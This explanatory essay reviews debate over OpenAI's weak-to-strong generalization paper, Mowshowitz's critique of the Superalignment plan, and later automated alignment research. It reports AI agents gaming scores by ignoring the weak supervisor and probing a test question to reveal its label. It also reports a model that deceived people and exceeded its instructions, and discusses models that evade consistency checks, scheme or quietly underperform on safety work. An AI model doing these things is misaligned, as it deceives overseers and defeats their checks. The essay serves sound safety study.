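Later that month OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said it had done badly on alignment tests, where it deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. This counts against Mowshowitz's low expectations, because the company acted on a safety warning at some commercial cost. It would be harder to stop a release if the safety staff objected and the leadership wanted to go ahead anyway.

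Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but worried that the company was the one making it. Mowshowitz's vetoes would mostly have stayed inside OpenAI. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors have strong incentives to exploit any delay.

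## Why did the weak-to-strong paper leave him sceptical?

Mowshowitz expected a model trained by weaker graders to learn what those graders approve of. Their approval is a good guide to the truth on questions they can answer, but he thought it would diverge from the truth on the harder questions, where people would need the method. The paper's experiments did little to settle this for him, and he already distrusted the plan they were part of.

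### The plan behind the paper

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. It gave the team four years to work out how to align a superintelligence, and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use that researcher at a huge scale to align a superintelligence. To align the automated researcher, the team planned to have AI help people judge difficult work, and to study how models generalize from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them.

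Mowshowitz reviewed the announcement that month and called the computing pledge far more than anyone had expected, though he pointed out that a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it had later. But he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. An AI that can do alignment research as well as a person can also do research on making AI more powerful, so the first step would already produce a dangerous system. If each system then aligned the next, he expected errors to build up as in a game of telephone. The team thought good enough alignment at the human level would do, but he couldn't see how anyone would later recover what had been lost.

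He added that if he had to pursue such a plan, he would start by getting a less capable system to align a more capable one. Five months later the team published an experiment of roughly that kind.

### How the experiment worked

OpenAI used small models in place of human supervisors and large models in place of superhuman AI. The largest had about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. For each task there were three steps:

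1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth, meaning labels known to be correct, and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's imperfect labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on ground truth, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The researchers then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

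PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. If the student only matches its supervisor, the PGR is zero.

The team hoped for a high PGR because a large model has already learned a lot in its original training. A model that can write complicated code can probably judge, at least roughly, whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels would only need to draw out the knowledge relevant to the task.

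| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even across very large gaps in size; often above 50% for the largest students | An added "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | Training through two models of intermediate size |
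| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. It helped most when the student was much larger than the supervisor and hurt slightly when the two were close in size.

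The last row matters most for real systems. Companies train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the result in that row was weak, the team concluded that the method would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

In chess, passing the lesson through intermediate models worked better than a single large jump, so a chain does not always lose information the way Mowshowitz's game of telephone does. But the method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. The chess experiment also measured accuracy at chess, which is much easier to define than alignment.

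### Was the result obvious?

OpenAI wrote that it was "not obvious why this should happen at all". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, replied that it was obvious to him. Mowshowitz quoted the exchange and didn't understand why the researchers were puzzled.

To illustrate Yudkowsky's reasoning, suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets a random 30% of them wrong. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so it learns that on any question the true answer has a 70% chance of being the label. If it always gives the more likely answer, it is right every time. With a ceiling of 100%, the PGR is 100%.

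Now suppose the supervisor gets 30% of the answers wrong because it always misreads double negatives. The student can learn that pattern too. If it does, it gives the same wrong answers with full confidence, scores 70%, and has a PGR of zero. If a third of the errors are systematic and the rest random, the student can reach 90%, for a PGR of 67%.

Yudkowsky offered the random case only as an example of why the general result was obvious. He thought the size of the improvement was hard to predict, but said a substantially different result would have astonished him. The paper acknowledged that its supervisors' errors were harder to deal with than random noise, because they depended on the question. It also found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's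 mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the true labels.

Less predictably, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is probably the paper's best evidence for optimism, but the researchers gave a good reason not to rely on it too heavily. A superhuman model will probably understand in detail how people think, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. The large models were also trained on plenty of human writing, which may have included examples of good performance on the experiment's tasks. Nobody can give a superhuman model examples of superhuman work in the same way.

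After asking around, Mowshowitz concluded that the results were unimpressive and shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. He came to think the paper's purpose was to give other researchers a working example to build on, since earlier descriptions of weak systems supervising strong ones had been very abstract. He was not unhappy that the paper existed, "so long as people do not treat it as something that it is not".

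### His argument with Jan Leike

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike explained how the method was meant to be used. For example, people might train a model to tell the truth on questions they can answer, and rely on it to apply the same idea of truth to questions they can't. Mowshowitz found this example encouraging because it "isn't obviously doomed". He thought it could work if people had a rich set of questions whose answers they were completely sure of, and if nothing but truth explained why those answers were approved.

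Mowshowitz thought even a few errors could spoil the method. As an invented example, suppose graders label 1,000 answers and make the same kind of mistake on 20 of them. A model that has learned what graders believe matches all 1,000 labels, while one that has learned to tell the truth matches 980, so training slightly favours the first. The two models behave almost identically until they meet questions that the graders usually get wrong. Mowshowitz did not expect such errors to correct themselves. Leike hoped that truth would be easier for a large model to learn, and the finding about larger students gives that hope some support.

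Leike also suggested combining the method with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who won. A powerful model would learn from these decisions and then judge new debates itself. Mowshowitz thought this would produce a model that could win debates before human judges and predict who else would win them. He expected much the same problem with any realistic set of human feedback.

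Leike also proposed surrounding a model with consistency checks. Researchers could ask it the same question in different ways, compare its claims with what they can see of its inner workings, or test whether its statements obey the laws of probability. With enough checks, only a truthful model or "an incredibly consistent liar" would pass. The aim was to make consistent lying too difficult for the best models of the day. Mowshowitz agreed that consistency is often easier to check than truth and that more checks would help for a while. But he thought that each round of checking also selects for systems that pass without telling the truth. For example, separated copies of a model might all detect that an honest answer depends on an odd exception. If each predicts that the others will miss it, the safest way to stay consistent is to give the ordinary, false answer.

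Mowshowitz and Leike also disagreed about whether judging work is easier than producing it, which much of Leike's plan assumed. As an example, Leike said he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong training, but when his colleague Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw it was worth pursuing. Mowshowitz thought the assumption was wrong and regretted that he had never managed to explain why convincingly.

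Leike used the assumption to estimate roughly how far the plan could reach. He wanted to align models with up to 10,000 times the effective training computation of a human-level model. Weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover another 10 to 100, leaving a factor of 10 to 100 for other methods. He put superintelligence beyond a factor of ten billion and hoped automated researchers would cover the remaining distance. Mowshowitz thought this placed unjustified faith in scaling laws. It also assumed that models at or above human level wouldn't find ways to improve themselves much faster than the computation suggested.

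Leike acknowledged the method's weakest point, which is that using it where nobody can check the answers requires a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. Leike didn't like taking the leap and suggested using the method to double-check other techniques. Mowshowitz appreciated this. He also expected the techniques to fail in ways researchers could observe if they designed the experiments well. For instance, they could limit what the human graders know until the problems appear, while other people still know the right answers.

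### A reply from LessWrong

A long comment under the LessWrong copy of *AI #43* developed that idea into a more hopeful case. The commenter, who was working on detecting AIs that tamper with measurements, proposed testing each technique in fields similar to the target field but with known answers. For example, to find out whether a method can supervise theoretical alignment research, researchers could try it on string theory without consulting string theorists, then ask them how it did. The method would then have to carry over only from one field to a similar one, rather than from weak models to strong ones. Days earlier, Ansh had argued in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the two approaches in the title were compatible ways of tackling the same problem, and the commenter wanted to test both in this way.

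The commenter conceded to Mowshowitz that a scheming model could work out which fields had hidden answers and behave well only in those. The commenter also conceded that even an honest model trained on many such fields might learn to predict what humans would conclude after checking, and that suitable fields would run out once models became moderately superhuman. Until then, though, the proposal lets researchers discover that a technique is failing before they depend on it, which is what Mowshowitz had hoped for.

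### The grants

Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply to OpenAI's $10 million fund for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a $75,000 stipend plus $75,000 in computing. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment. The fund included more than $2 million that the team had planned to award as prizes, which Burns had mentioned in a preview talk about the paper.

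Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI and hoped people would refine this way of giving grants and use it on a larger scale. What the grants achieved is unclear, and the team that launched them broke up three months after applications closed. He was much less pleased with OpenAI's paper that week on governing AI agents, which he thought said little.

### What happened to the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. This counts against the part of the plan Mowshowitz had praised, but it is little evidence for or against his technical doubts, since the team had less than a year of its planned four. Leike moved to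 Anthropic and kept working on the same problem.

### Do strong students copy systematic errors?

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later confirmed the basic effect, finding that strong students consistently beat weak supervisors on 21 sets of language questions. Its attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently. These results fit Yudkowsky's view that the effect was to be expected, and make OpenAI's claim that researchers could readily improve on it look weaker.

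The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that only 2 to 20 people worked full time on weak-to-strong generalization. In one of the studies it lists, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that a student model gains more when its supervisor's knowledge differs from its own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. A student can't correct mistakes it shares with its supervisor, so the second finding supports Mowshowitz's worry, at least where one AI supervises another.

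### Can AI do alignment research?

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, applied the plan to its own central problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training on two small open models, using people's preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

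Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and on coding, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected their implementation was at fault, because they had tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

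The agents also cheated. Some noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. Others changed their answer to a single test question and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Mowshowitz had feared something similar about graders, though these agents were searching for a higher score rather than generalising from flawed labels. He was also right that failures would be visible, since the researchers caught the cheating and disqualified the results.

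This study offers support to both sides of the argument about judging. The researchers spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, as Leike would have predicted. But Anthropic concluded that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, because ideas were now so easy to produce.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went beyond weak-to-strong training in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception and flattery, and the agents reduced all ten. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The fixes held up on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is the strongest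 evidence against Mowshowitz's pessimism about automated alignment research, but his doubts were mostly about faults that people don't know how to measure.

### Can AI judge alignment research?

Models do much worse when they have no score to optimize. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig et al. estimated that an experienced human would agree on 77%, even though they kept only judgements in which the researchers felt strongly confident.

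This supports Mowshowitz's doubt that judging is reliably the easy part, though indirectly. Picking a promising proposal is different from checking finished work, and Leike claimed only that judging is easier than producing. But Leike's plan needed AI to help people judge research, including research with no obvious measure of success.

An automated researcher must also do its best work on alignment. In 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that nothing in Leike's methods made an AI more or less suited to alignment than to other research. If a model did worse work on safety than on other subjects and didn't disclose it, people who relied on AI to judge the research might not notice.
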